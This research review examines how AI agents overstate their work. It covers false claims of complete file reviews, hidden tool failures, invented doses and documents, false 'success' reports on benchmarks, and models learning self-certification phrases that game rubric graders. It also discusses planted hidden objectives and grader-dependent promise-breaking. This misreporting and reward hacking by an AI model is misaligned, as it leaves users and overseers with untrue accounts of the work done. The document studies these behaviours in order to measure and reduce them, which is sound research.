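Agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file.

Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines needed to spot it and 1.8% of the time otherwise, so the false claim did not itself cause the misses. The runs that admitted a gap did worst of all, missing 76.8% of defects, partly because many of them came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to notice. But a user who reads an admission knows that someone still has to check the other files. In one release check, Opus 5 found three of the four defects and told its user that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample". The fourth defect was in one of the 46 files it had never opened, and the user had no reason to look there.

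Agents also made false claims about files they had read. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, in some runs it approved the proof after restating the faulty step in corrected form. It then reported that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. OverclaimBench does not detect this kind of falsehood because its verdicts depend only on which files the agent opened.

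### Handing the work to subagents

Smyth and colleagues tested whether subagents would help, since agents that read more have less unread material to hide. In 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, they required delegation in half and forbade it in the other half.

Requiring subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The researchers concluded that subagents improve coverage without improving honesty.

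The share of all reports that mislead matters more to a user who cannot tell which reviews are complete. That share, calculated from the same figures, fell from 46% to about 31% with delegation. It fell because delegation left fewer gaps to disclose, even though the agents disclosed a smaller share of the remaining gaps.

Some of those agents may not have known about the gap. If a subagent skips two files and says it has finished, the main agent may repeat the claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that internal tests suggested the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

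The experiment also suggests that small changes to a prompt matter a lot. In the main test, Opus 5 never used subagents, and it touched every file in 39 of 100 runs. When an added instruction forbade subagents and told it to do "all of the work yourself", it touched every file in 72. The model may have taken those words as a request to be thorough, but the researchers did not test this.

### Tasks that cannot be done

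The agents in OverclaimBench could have avoided a false report by finishing the work. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed that option by obstructing every task. They wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law, and checked whether the agent told the user about the problem.

An agent's final report is called "upward deception" when it would lead a reader to count the task as a success but the full transcript shows a failure. The name comes from research on employees who conceal bad news from their superiors. The definition does not require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

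Eleven models attempted the tasks, and GPT-5 judged their responses. In the third row below, a response counted as concealment if the agent took its answer from the wrong file without disclosing that it could not open the right one. In the other rows, a response counted as concealment if the agent did not report the problem.

| Obstacle | Average rate of concealment | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
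| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| The file does not contain the answer | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is not | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
| The file to download does not exist | 58.4% | 0.0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

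The averages here are calculated from the individual models' rates. The paper prints 60.68% for the last row, but that does not match its own figures.

One agent searched for the dose of a drug and its log recorded "Dose found: None", but it then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Some agents that could not download a document wrote one themselves and saved it under the requested name. When the document did not exist, this happened in about 45% of runs. The judge excused an agent if its reply or the invented file contained any hint that the content was made up. GPT-5 often wrote such files, but it always labelled them as made up.

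Part of the concealment came from the required answer format. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a letter from a multiple-choice list, which left little room to report a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three models with high concealment rates, the rates fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. In a separate test, they told the same models not to guess and to report anything that went wrong. Concealment fell by 33 to 48 percentage points, but the models still hid the problem in 25% to 50% of cases.

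GPT-5's results show that an improvement in honesty can be narrow. It always reported the problem when the document did not exist, but when the document existed and only the download tool was missing, it concealed the problem 72.5% of the time. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's specific training against deception probably explains the first result. The later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The tests differ too much to show that honesty got worse, but honesty about missing documents evidently did not carry over to honesty about skipped files.

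### Claims checked against a database

An AI agent in customer service may tell someone that a refund is on its way when nobody has issued it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false reports like this in runs that others had recorded on two benchmarks.

In the first, tau2-bench, an agent deals with simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company and changes records in a database. A program then compares the database with the correct final state. Advani searched the agents' closing messages in failed runs for phrases that claim success, such as "all set", and phrases that admit failure, such as "I cannot". A message that claimed success without admitting failure counted as a "false success".

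Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed, and agents reported success in 616 of the failed runs. These false successes made up 35.6% of failures and about 6% of all runs. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

Some of these messages may have been true about the part of the task the agent completed. If an agent cancels a flight but doesn't issue the refund, the run fails, and the phrase search counts "your flight has been cancelled" as a false success even though the statement is accurate. A hand check of 200 messages agreed with the search in 91.5% of cases, so the labels are reasonably good, but a few partial successes may still be counted as false successes.

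False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but 3% in the telephone tasks. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether a fix worked, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because no other part of the benchmark works this way and other differences could explain the gap.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, doesn't require interpreting the agents' phrases. Its agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and music, and at the end they write either "success" or "fail" in a database field. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs where they filled in this field (75.8%). These figures cover only two of the four agent designs, because the other two write "success" whenever they finish. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) are also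 old by 2026 standards.

When agents failed AppWorld's easiest tasks, they falsely reported success 88.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% on its hardest tasks. A user could still see more false reports on hard tasks, as the DoltHub developer's experience suggested, because agents normally fail those tasks more often.

The rate of false success claims also depends on how researchers define a claim. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents control a robot arm and judge from camera images and sensor readings whether they have completed the task. Agents in three configurations falsely claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. These rates are fairly low partly because many attempts ran out of budget before the agent gave a verdict. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used a much looser criterion on simulated business tasks, counting failed trials in which the agent changed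 at least one record and then signed off normally. Of 79,853 failed trials, 80.88% met this criterion. Signing off implies that the work is finished, but an agent can sign off without telling the user anything false.

### What developers and evaluators report

Developers now look for the same fault in their own models. Smyth and colleagues report that the system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, described agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, and reported more cheating on its hardest tasks.

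Anthropic ran an automated audit of Opus 5 with about 3,200 sessions, in which one model put it through simulated scenarios and another scored its behaviour. Opus 5 scored much better than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 on avoiding deception, including important facts and disclosing its own bad or lazy behaviour. The scores depend on the choice of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models, so they don't measure how often Opus 5 misleads people. OverclaimBench gives some independent support for the improvement. When Opus 5 left a review incomplete, it admitted this 41% of the time, more than any other model, but made a false claim in the other 59% of cases.

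Anthropic also monitored internal use of the model and found answers that seriously misrepresented how the model had reached them in less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. This is compatible with the much higher rates in the tests, because the monitor counted only fairly severe cases that it caught, and many of the outputs will have contained no claim about completed work.

Claude Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the card's alignment section and judged that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, revised the text, and said it planned to develop new measures of overconfidence.

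### Small gains have not been tested

All of these experiments test for false claims or undisclosed failures, and most of them check a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent opened the file or whether the database is correct. Like the field studies, they would not flag the "tremendous progress" message from the opening example.

None of these studies varies the size of a gain and measures how enthusiastically the agent describes it. An experimenter could arrange for otherwise similar sessions to end with one, ten or a hundred more tests passing than at the start. Readers could then rate the enthusiasm of each report with the numbers removed, which would show whether enthusiasm rises with the gain.

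The closest evidence so far is a complaint from people at Anthropic who tried Opus 5 before its release. They noticed "over-dramatic phrasing, with superlative descriptions". The card does not give a count of these cases or specify whether the superlatives described the model's own work.

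## Is inflated praise of one's own work a form of sycophancy?

Sycophancy normally means flattering someone else, so Tekofsky was stretching the word when she joked that a model in the AI Village was sycophantic toward itself. Whether an agent that oversells its own progress is being sycophantic depends on how one defines the term. This matters in practice because developers already test and train their models against sycophancy, and that work may also reduce inflated self-praise if it is a form of sycophancy. Otherwise, a model could pass every sycophancy test and still announce "tremendous progress" after fixing one test out of 120.

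### Echoing what the user believes

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) defined sycophancy narrowly, as giving responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. They tested five assistants that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most. The assistants also often went along when a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, although they could name the right one when asked.

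The agent in the 200-test example isn't sycophantic by this definition, because its user hasn't said how well the work is going and the agent has no view to echo. The agent would be more sycophantic if the user had written "I think this redesign will fix most of the failures" and it had then called a gain of one test tremendous. But the definition still fits an overclaim better than inflated wording, because an agent that gives the correct count has not obviously sacrificed the truth.

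Sharma and colleagues also described sycophancy more loosely, as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Boasting could easily fit that description, but a transcript rarely shows whether a model is seeking approval. Most later researchers have therefore defined sycophancy by what models write rather than by their motives.

### Protecting the user's self-image

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader definition, based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in dealings with others. It defines social sycophancy as preserving the user's face to excess. A model can do this by affirming the user or by avoiding anything that would challenge them, even when the user hasn't stated a belief.

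Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people on the same requests for advice. The models offered emotional validation in 72% of their answers, compared with 22% for people. They also avoided giving direct guidance more often (84% vs. 21%) and accepted the user's framing of the problem more often (88% vs. 60%).

To rule out the possibility that models side with users because they apply different moral standards from the people they are compared with, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 1,591 personal disputes from the other party's perspective. On average, models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of these pairs, which a model applying any consistent standard would not have done.

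Under this definition, a report of "tremendous progress" could be sycophantic even if the user had expressed no opinion. The user chose the project and perhaps the approach, and an upbeat report spares them the news that it is going badly. But the definition still concerns the user's self-image, so it would be hard to apply to an agent that praised its own cleverness in a way unrelated to the user or their choices.

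Research on sycophancy has mostly not considered self-praise. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours they described by whether a model responds to the user's positions or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or subtly. The largest category, covered by 44 papers, was giving in to a user's factual error. Only 12 papers covered open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. The scheme has no category for a model's praise of its own work.

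Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise of the user averaged 1.74. The item closest to an inflated progress report was "a generally positive tone not directed at the user", which belonged to a group of subtle behaviours that averaged 0.14, close to neutral. The experts disagreed a great deal, so we can't draw firm conclusions from the survey about behaviours it didn't ask about.

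People who rate conversations may have a different idea of what counts as sycophancy. According to Ye and colleagues' summary, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) found that perceived sycophancy has three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters might well see an agent's rocket emoji as excitement, whether the agent is congratulating the user or itself.

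These differences in definition can reverse a comparison between models. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. A good score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent's progress reports are accurate.

### The case for calling it sycophancy

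An agent that praises its own progress is usually also praising the user's project. The user decided that the program was worth building, often chose the design, and wants the work to succeed, so they have more at stake than the agent in whether the praise is true. When the agent reports "tremendous progress," it gives the user good news and implies that their plan is sound.

Some developers already define sycophancy in a way that nearly covers inflated praise of one's own work. Willison's *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"* quotes Anthropic's description of an automatic classifier that the company used to study requests for personal guidance. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude gave "praise proportional to the merit of ideas", and it found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations. Inflated wording fails the same standard, though it exaggerates the merit of a result instead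 of an idea.

The best measurements of disproportionate praise come from Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*. They gave models contributions of known quality, such as right and wrong answers to mathematics problems and good and bad moral arguments, from users with different levels of expected ability. A professor who solves 5 + 5 deserves less praise than a small child who does so. For each response, the researchers calculated

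excess praise = max(0, P − W)

where P is the praise in the response, scored sentence by sentence for intensity, and W is the praise that the situation warrants. W increases with the gap between the quality of the contribution and what one would expect of that user, and levels off at an upper limit. The researchers set its exact shape to match their own judgments of about 1,000 responses. Two experienced schoolteachers who judged responses independently agreed with them only moderately, so the boundary between generous and excessive praise is partly a matter of taste.

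Excess praise appeared in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash, partly because the models adjusted their praise very little to what the user had achieved. When Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's conversations into ten groups by how much praise they warranted, the average warranted amount rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, roughly 200-fold. The average amount GPT-5.4 gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

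An agent that calls a gain of one test "tremendous", and would say much the same about a gain of a hundred, has the same fault. But the finding covers only praise of users, so assuming that models judge their own results just as loosely would be a guess.

Two details make the guess more plausible. Most of the praise was for what the user had produced, with much less for their intelligence or effort. In a coding session, the agent produces the work on the user's behalf, so praise for it credits both of them. Models also gave excess praise more often when the researchers added "What do you think?" to the same user message. The rate rose from 7.1% to 15.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen, with smaller increases for the other two models. A user who asks an agent how the work is going is also asking for an evaluation.

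Other results in the study point the other way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excess praise in 41.9% of responses to moral arguments but in only 1.3% of responses to economics questions with a definite answer. A test suite also gives definite answers, which should leave less room for flattery. But whether passing 81 of 200 tests is a big step forward is a matter of interpretation, and the models overpraised most on such matters.

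### The case against

Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from sycophancy, which they define as echoing a view that the user has expressed. The prompts in their file-review tests expressed no view, and the agents overclaimed anyway. Their overclaiming was therefore not sycophancy in this narrow sense, but the agents could still have been trying to please the user, since anyone who asks for a review of 240 files would obviously like to hear that all 240 have been read.

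In those tests, the agents exaggerated their own thoroughness, which is harder to reconcile with either definition. They reported most of the planted defects they had seen, so they often praised their own work in the same report that gave the user bad news about the files. A model trying to protect the user's feelings would probably go easier on the user's code. The comparison is imperfect because this user had asked for problems and might be pleased to get a list of them, but the exaggeration still made the agent look good without improving the user's self-image.

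Another objection is that agents also exaggerate when they aren't addressing a user. In the AI Village, for example, one agent told the others that a charity's refusal was an endorsement. If agents exaggerate their work to one another as readily as to people, flattering the user can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence for this is thin. The Village case was about how agents received a shared tool, and humans can read the group chat, so the agents may not have been writing only for one another. An audience of agents also doesn't rule out sycophancy. Ye and colleagues' review includes a 2025 paper by Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang that applies the word "sycophancy" to agents that copy one another's answers in a debate without reasoning independently. A model that learned to please people might try to please any reader.

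Most inflated progress reports are not sycophancy under the narrow definition, because the user has expressed no view to echo. Some probably are under the broad definition, but others look more like ordinary self-promotion or a verbal habit.

### Agreement and praise inside a model

Even flattering a user and agreeing with them may have little in common inside a model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) examined this in several open-weight models, using simple arithmetic and factual questions in which a user makes a claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. They separately varied whether the claim was correct and whether the response contained praise such as "You are fantastic". They kept only questions the model could answer correctly when the user expressed no view, so that agreement with a false claim was unlikely to come from ignorance.

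Each layer of a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations for responses that showed it and subtracted the average for responses that didn't. This gave them directions associated with sycophantic agreement (with a false claim), genuine agreement (with a true one) and praise.

They then compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the main model, Qwen3-30B, the similarity between the directions for the two kinds of agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers but fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's similarity to each of them was below 0.2 at every layer.

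To test whether these separate directions affect what a model writes, Vennemeyer and colleagues added each one to the activations while the model was responding. In Qwen3-30B, adding the praise direction changed the rate of praise by an average of 9.3 percentage points across layers and the agreement rates by no more than 0.4 points on average. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 points and the other rates by about one. The effects were less separate in a small Llama model, where adding the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and agreement by up to 7.9. When the researchers removed one behaviour's direction from the activations, they could still detect the other behaviours, apart from some overlap between the two kinds of agreement in the early layers.

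Training a model to stop agreeing with false claims may therefore not reduce its flattery. The evidence is weaker for praise than for agreement, because the researchers inserted the praise themselves, did not separate deserved from undeserved compliments, and had no benchmark of naturally occurring praise to check the result against.

All of the praise was also for the user. This work didn't measure where a model represents praise of its own work, but an experimenter could use the same method to study it, by suppressing the direction for praising users while an agent writes a progress report. If "tremendous progress" became "one more test passes", the two kinds of praise would probably share a mechanism. If the inflated praise remained, that would be a reason to treat it as a separate behaviour.

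### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of excessive praise in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was too agreeable. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

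Willison reproduces a widely shared example in which a user proposed a business selling "shit on a stick" and GPT-4o called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "genius". Willison at first suspected that the cause was an instruction to match the user's "vibe", but later noted that OpenAI had confirmed it was not.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main training signal keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

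The problem got through OpenAI's review because its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and released the update because of the users' response. It has since said it will add such evaluations and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

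GPT-4o was praising users' ideas in conversation, and neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions the model overselling its own work. But the episode shows that a model can become far more effusive without its developer intending it, and that people may at first reward it for this. An evaluation that looks for sycophancy only in responses to users' ideas could miss the same change in an agent's progress reports.

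### An experiment that would decide

The competing explanations make different predictions about how the agent would report the same work in different circumstances. An experimenter could cut off the transcript of the 200-test session just before the final report and have the agent write that report many times under each of several conditions. The user might say they hope the approach succeeds, say they expect it to fail, or say nothing. The agent might write for the user, for another agent, or for a log file that no one is expected to read. The transcript might present the work as the agent's own, another agent's, or the user's.

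| If the agent is... | Changing the user's stated hopes | Writing for another agent or a log file | Crediting the work to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| echoing the user's view | Enthusiasm follows the hopes, with no inflation if the user states none | Inflation falls | Little change |
| protecting the user's self-image | Enthusiasm follows the hopes, but some inflation remains if the user states none | Inflation falls | Little change if another agent did the work; more inflation if the user did |
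| promoting itself | Little change | Inflation remains if the reader might judge the agent | Inflation falls |
| using enthusiastic wording by habit | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The most informative condition would be one in which progress is bad news for the user. Suppose one user wants to show that an old system can be repaired, and another wants permission to replace it. One more passing test slightly helps the first user's case and hurts the second's. An agent that calls the gain tremendous to the first user and negligible to the second is telling each what they want to hear. If it calls the gain tremendous to both, it is not adapting its praise to either. Cheng and colleagues used the same logic when they presented both sides of a dispute.

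The experimenter would also need to vary the size of the gain, for example by comparing one more passing test with a hundred more. People write more drily in a log than in a message to a colleague, so less enthusiasm in the log would not by itself show that the agent had been flattering the user. If an agent describes the two gains in nearly the same terms to the user but distinguishes them clearly in the log, the user's presence is distorting its judgment.

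None of these studies includes the full experiment, but two include parts of it, using other people's work. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, and changed only a sentence in which the user said that they liked, disliked, had written or had not written the text. The feedback was frequently more positive when the user said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept the user's contribution the same and changed only whether the user asked for an opinion. Neither group asked a model to evaluate something it had just made, or changed who would read the answer.

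## Does training reward upbeat reports?

An agent's tone may come partly from its training. During reinforcement learning, a person, a reward model, or an LLM judge applying a rubric (a written list of criteria) scores the model's outputs. If cheerful reports get slightly higher scores, the model will learn to write more of them.

### How a small preference could grow

An invented example shows how large the effect might be. Suppose a reward model scores each report as

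r = q + bt

where q is the quality of the work and the report, t is 1 if the tone is upbeat and 0 if it isn't, and b is the bonus for an upbeat tone. Developers often fit reward models to pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two reports are equally good and only one is upbeat, the difference is b. With b = 0.5, the upbeat report wins 62% of comparisons. Evaluators with this preference would look fairly impartial, since they would still choose the dry report 38% of the time.

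Training then pushes the model towards high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Here, training maximises the average of r minus β times the drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty and drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each report by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Between reports of equal quality, q cancels out, so this multiplies the odds of an upbeat tone by e^(b/β).

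With b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is e^5, or about 148. If the starting model wrote upbeat reports 10% of the time, the odds go from 1 to 9 against to about 16.5 to 1 in favour, and the share rises to 94%. Smaller preferences also have a visible effect:

| Bonus b | Comparisons won by the upbeat report | Upbeat reports after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 58% |
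| 0.5 | 62% | 94% |

All these inputs are made up, and the result depends heavily on them. With b = 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the share would reach only 23%. The calculation also assumes that training finds the best solution, and a real training run may stop well before it does.

In this example, an upbeat report earns the same bonus whether the gain is one test or a hundred. Training would make reports upbeat 94% of the time either way, so the user could learn nothing from the tone. To teach calibrated praise, the grader would have to deduct points when the praise exceeds the gain. Replacing the bonus with a penalty of 0.5 for upbeat reports of small gains would make less than 0.1% of small-gain reports upbeat.

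The same arithmetic works if t stands for a claim that all the tests pass. A grader that can't check the claim may give credit for it, and training would then favour overclaims as well as inflated wording. An upbeat report that leaves out a failure still scores higher than a dry, complete one if the grader notices the omission but deducts less than 0.5 for it.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar equation, in which a judge's score is the true reward plus bias and random noise. One of the biases it lists is "self-certification", which means giving a response credit for vouching for itself. The paper describes reward hacking as training that raises the bias part of the score instead of the true reward.

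### Graders that take a model's word for it

Researchers worried about this before coding agents were common. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback could make a model better at convincing people its answers were right without improving the answers. The models they studied are now old, but researchers have found similar results with AI graders.

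One of them comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes training models to simulate the environments in which agents work, rather than to act as assistants. The simulator predicts what a terminal, website or other tool would return in response to an agent's command, and an LLM judge scores the prediction on five criteria. The simulator learned to insert assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores without making the simulation more faithful.

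In response, the researchers added a rule-based check for some of the data, which the judge's biases could not affect. They also told the judge to require an exact match wherever only one output was correct, so that self-praise would not raise the score there, and they removed the simulator's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction. They don't say how many points the self-praise had added, so the case shows that the mechanism can occur but not how strong it is. It also shows that a model can learn self-praise with no user to flatter, because the simulator was only imitating tool output.

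Yang and colleagues mention an earlier case from SALMON, a method for training an assistant with AI feedback. The assistant began adding evaluations to its answers, calling them helpful or perfect, and its developers added a principle against judging its own performance. Other papers describe the same habit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites He and colleagues on long self-evaluations that fooled rubric graders, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of bare statements like "I have ensured safety".

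*OPD Before RL* (2026) measures how much credit such statements can earn. Its researchers searched training outputs for phrases claiming that an answer was correct or met the rubric. When a model regraded the flagged responses with instructions not to reward such claims alone, the rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Part of the drop may have occurred because the instructions made the grader stricter overall. The responses were also selected for making such claims, so the result does not show that half of a typical rubric score is undeserved.

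A model can also become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B on school mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a judge without an answer key as the reward. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs and fell slightly in the other two. The share of correct answers stayed close to 24% in all five. When a second judge, from a different model family, regraded two of the three runs in which acceptance had risen, its acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from about 35% to over 60%, so the new answers weren't just exploiting a quirk of the first judge. When the reward came from a verifier that had solved the problem without seeing the model's answer, the verifier's pass rate stayed in line with accuracy.

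These experiments are mainly evidence about overclaims. The judges gave credit for statements that something was correct or complete, and an answer can be convincing without being cheerful.

One result on tone points in the opposite direction. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes models trained with a lie detector as part of the oversight. The smallest Qwen model began nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately", followed by a phrase like "I must inform you". Many of these responses were truthful, but the opening appeared regardless of content. Graders can apparently teach a gloomy manner as well as a cheerful one. If a developer rewarded modest progress reports, an agent might learn to write "only minor progress" after every session, which would be no better calibrated than always calling the progress "tremendous".

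One result seems to contradict the idea that training rewards upbeat reports. According to Yang and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues tested a fixed, persuasive reply with no information about the task on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares two models' answers. The reply won less than 1% of the time against answers from GPT-4. Replies built to exploit the structure of the judge's prompt did much better, so the judge could be manipulated, but persuasion alone rarely worked.

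This rules out a judge that scores mostly on tone, but it is compatible with a small bonus for it. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a 1% win rate means the reply scored about 4.6 points below its opponent. If its persuasive tone earned a bonus of 0.5 points, its quality would have to be at least 5.1 points lower, which is plausible when one of the replies doesn't address the task. A bonus of that size would matter when comparing two competent reports on the same hour's work, where the gap in quality may be close to zero.

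### Learning what graders like

Training may teach a model specific phrases that earned high scores. It may also teach the model to predict what graders like and produce it, and that habit could show up on tasks where nobody rewarded it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built a model with this habit. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and trained a model on synthetic documents that described the errors as real. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of them, using a simulated reward model that had those errors. The finished model also exploited the other five, which training had never rewarded. It also picked up new ones from its prompt. After reading a news article claiming that reward models give higher scores to answers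 with code blocks, it put a needless code block in its answer to an unrelated question.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using a simpler training method based on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses. Their model also generalised to the held-out errors. They note that real errors in reward models contribute to the kind of sycophancy Sharma and colleagues studied.

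By analogy, a model that believed graders like good news might give upbeat reports in coding sessions, even if its training there had never rewarded them. But both teams planted the belief and then rewarded the model for acting on it, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training has the same effect.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closer to testing that. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities, with no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, in a task it could not complete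 without breaking that promise.

The version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So later in training, the model's honesty depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewards. The same pattern appeared in a second test, of whether the model would falsify a regulatory report.

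The researchers also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 evaluations, the model sided with the grader more strongly later in training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The model's behaviour changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader. The trend was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

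This study does not test inflated wording, because broken promises and falsified reports are falsehoods and the choice of quotation marks is not a way to impress a user. It also measures how a model responds to beliefs about graders, not what real graders reward. The method could be applied to tone by teaching one copy of a model that graders like enthusiastic reports and another that they like restrained ones. If the copies differed sharply in their enthusiasm for the same small gain, that would show that the model's tone depends on what it believes will score well.

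### Greenblatt's hypothesis

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has given the most detailed account of how training might cause overselling. He based it mainly on his own work with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which often involved very hard tasks where agents ran for a long time unsupervised.

Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left large, loosely specified tasks unfinished and then claimed to have finished them. Its reports listed at length what it had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or left out what was missing. It tended to skip the trickier parts, especially where a reader couldn't easily tell whether they were complete. He almost never saw an agent say it was unsure whether it had done a good job.

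In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something, and to let users interrupt it at certain points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones and had no interruption points. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the agent described an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". This was accurate but incomplete, and it presented the unfinished work as a design decision.

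Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He doesn't think this is usually deliberate. He suspects it comes from a mix of habits that scored well in training, helped along by motivated reasoning. He says he has not seen Anthropic's models tell direct and obviously intentional lies.

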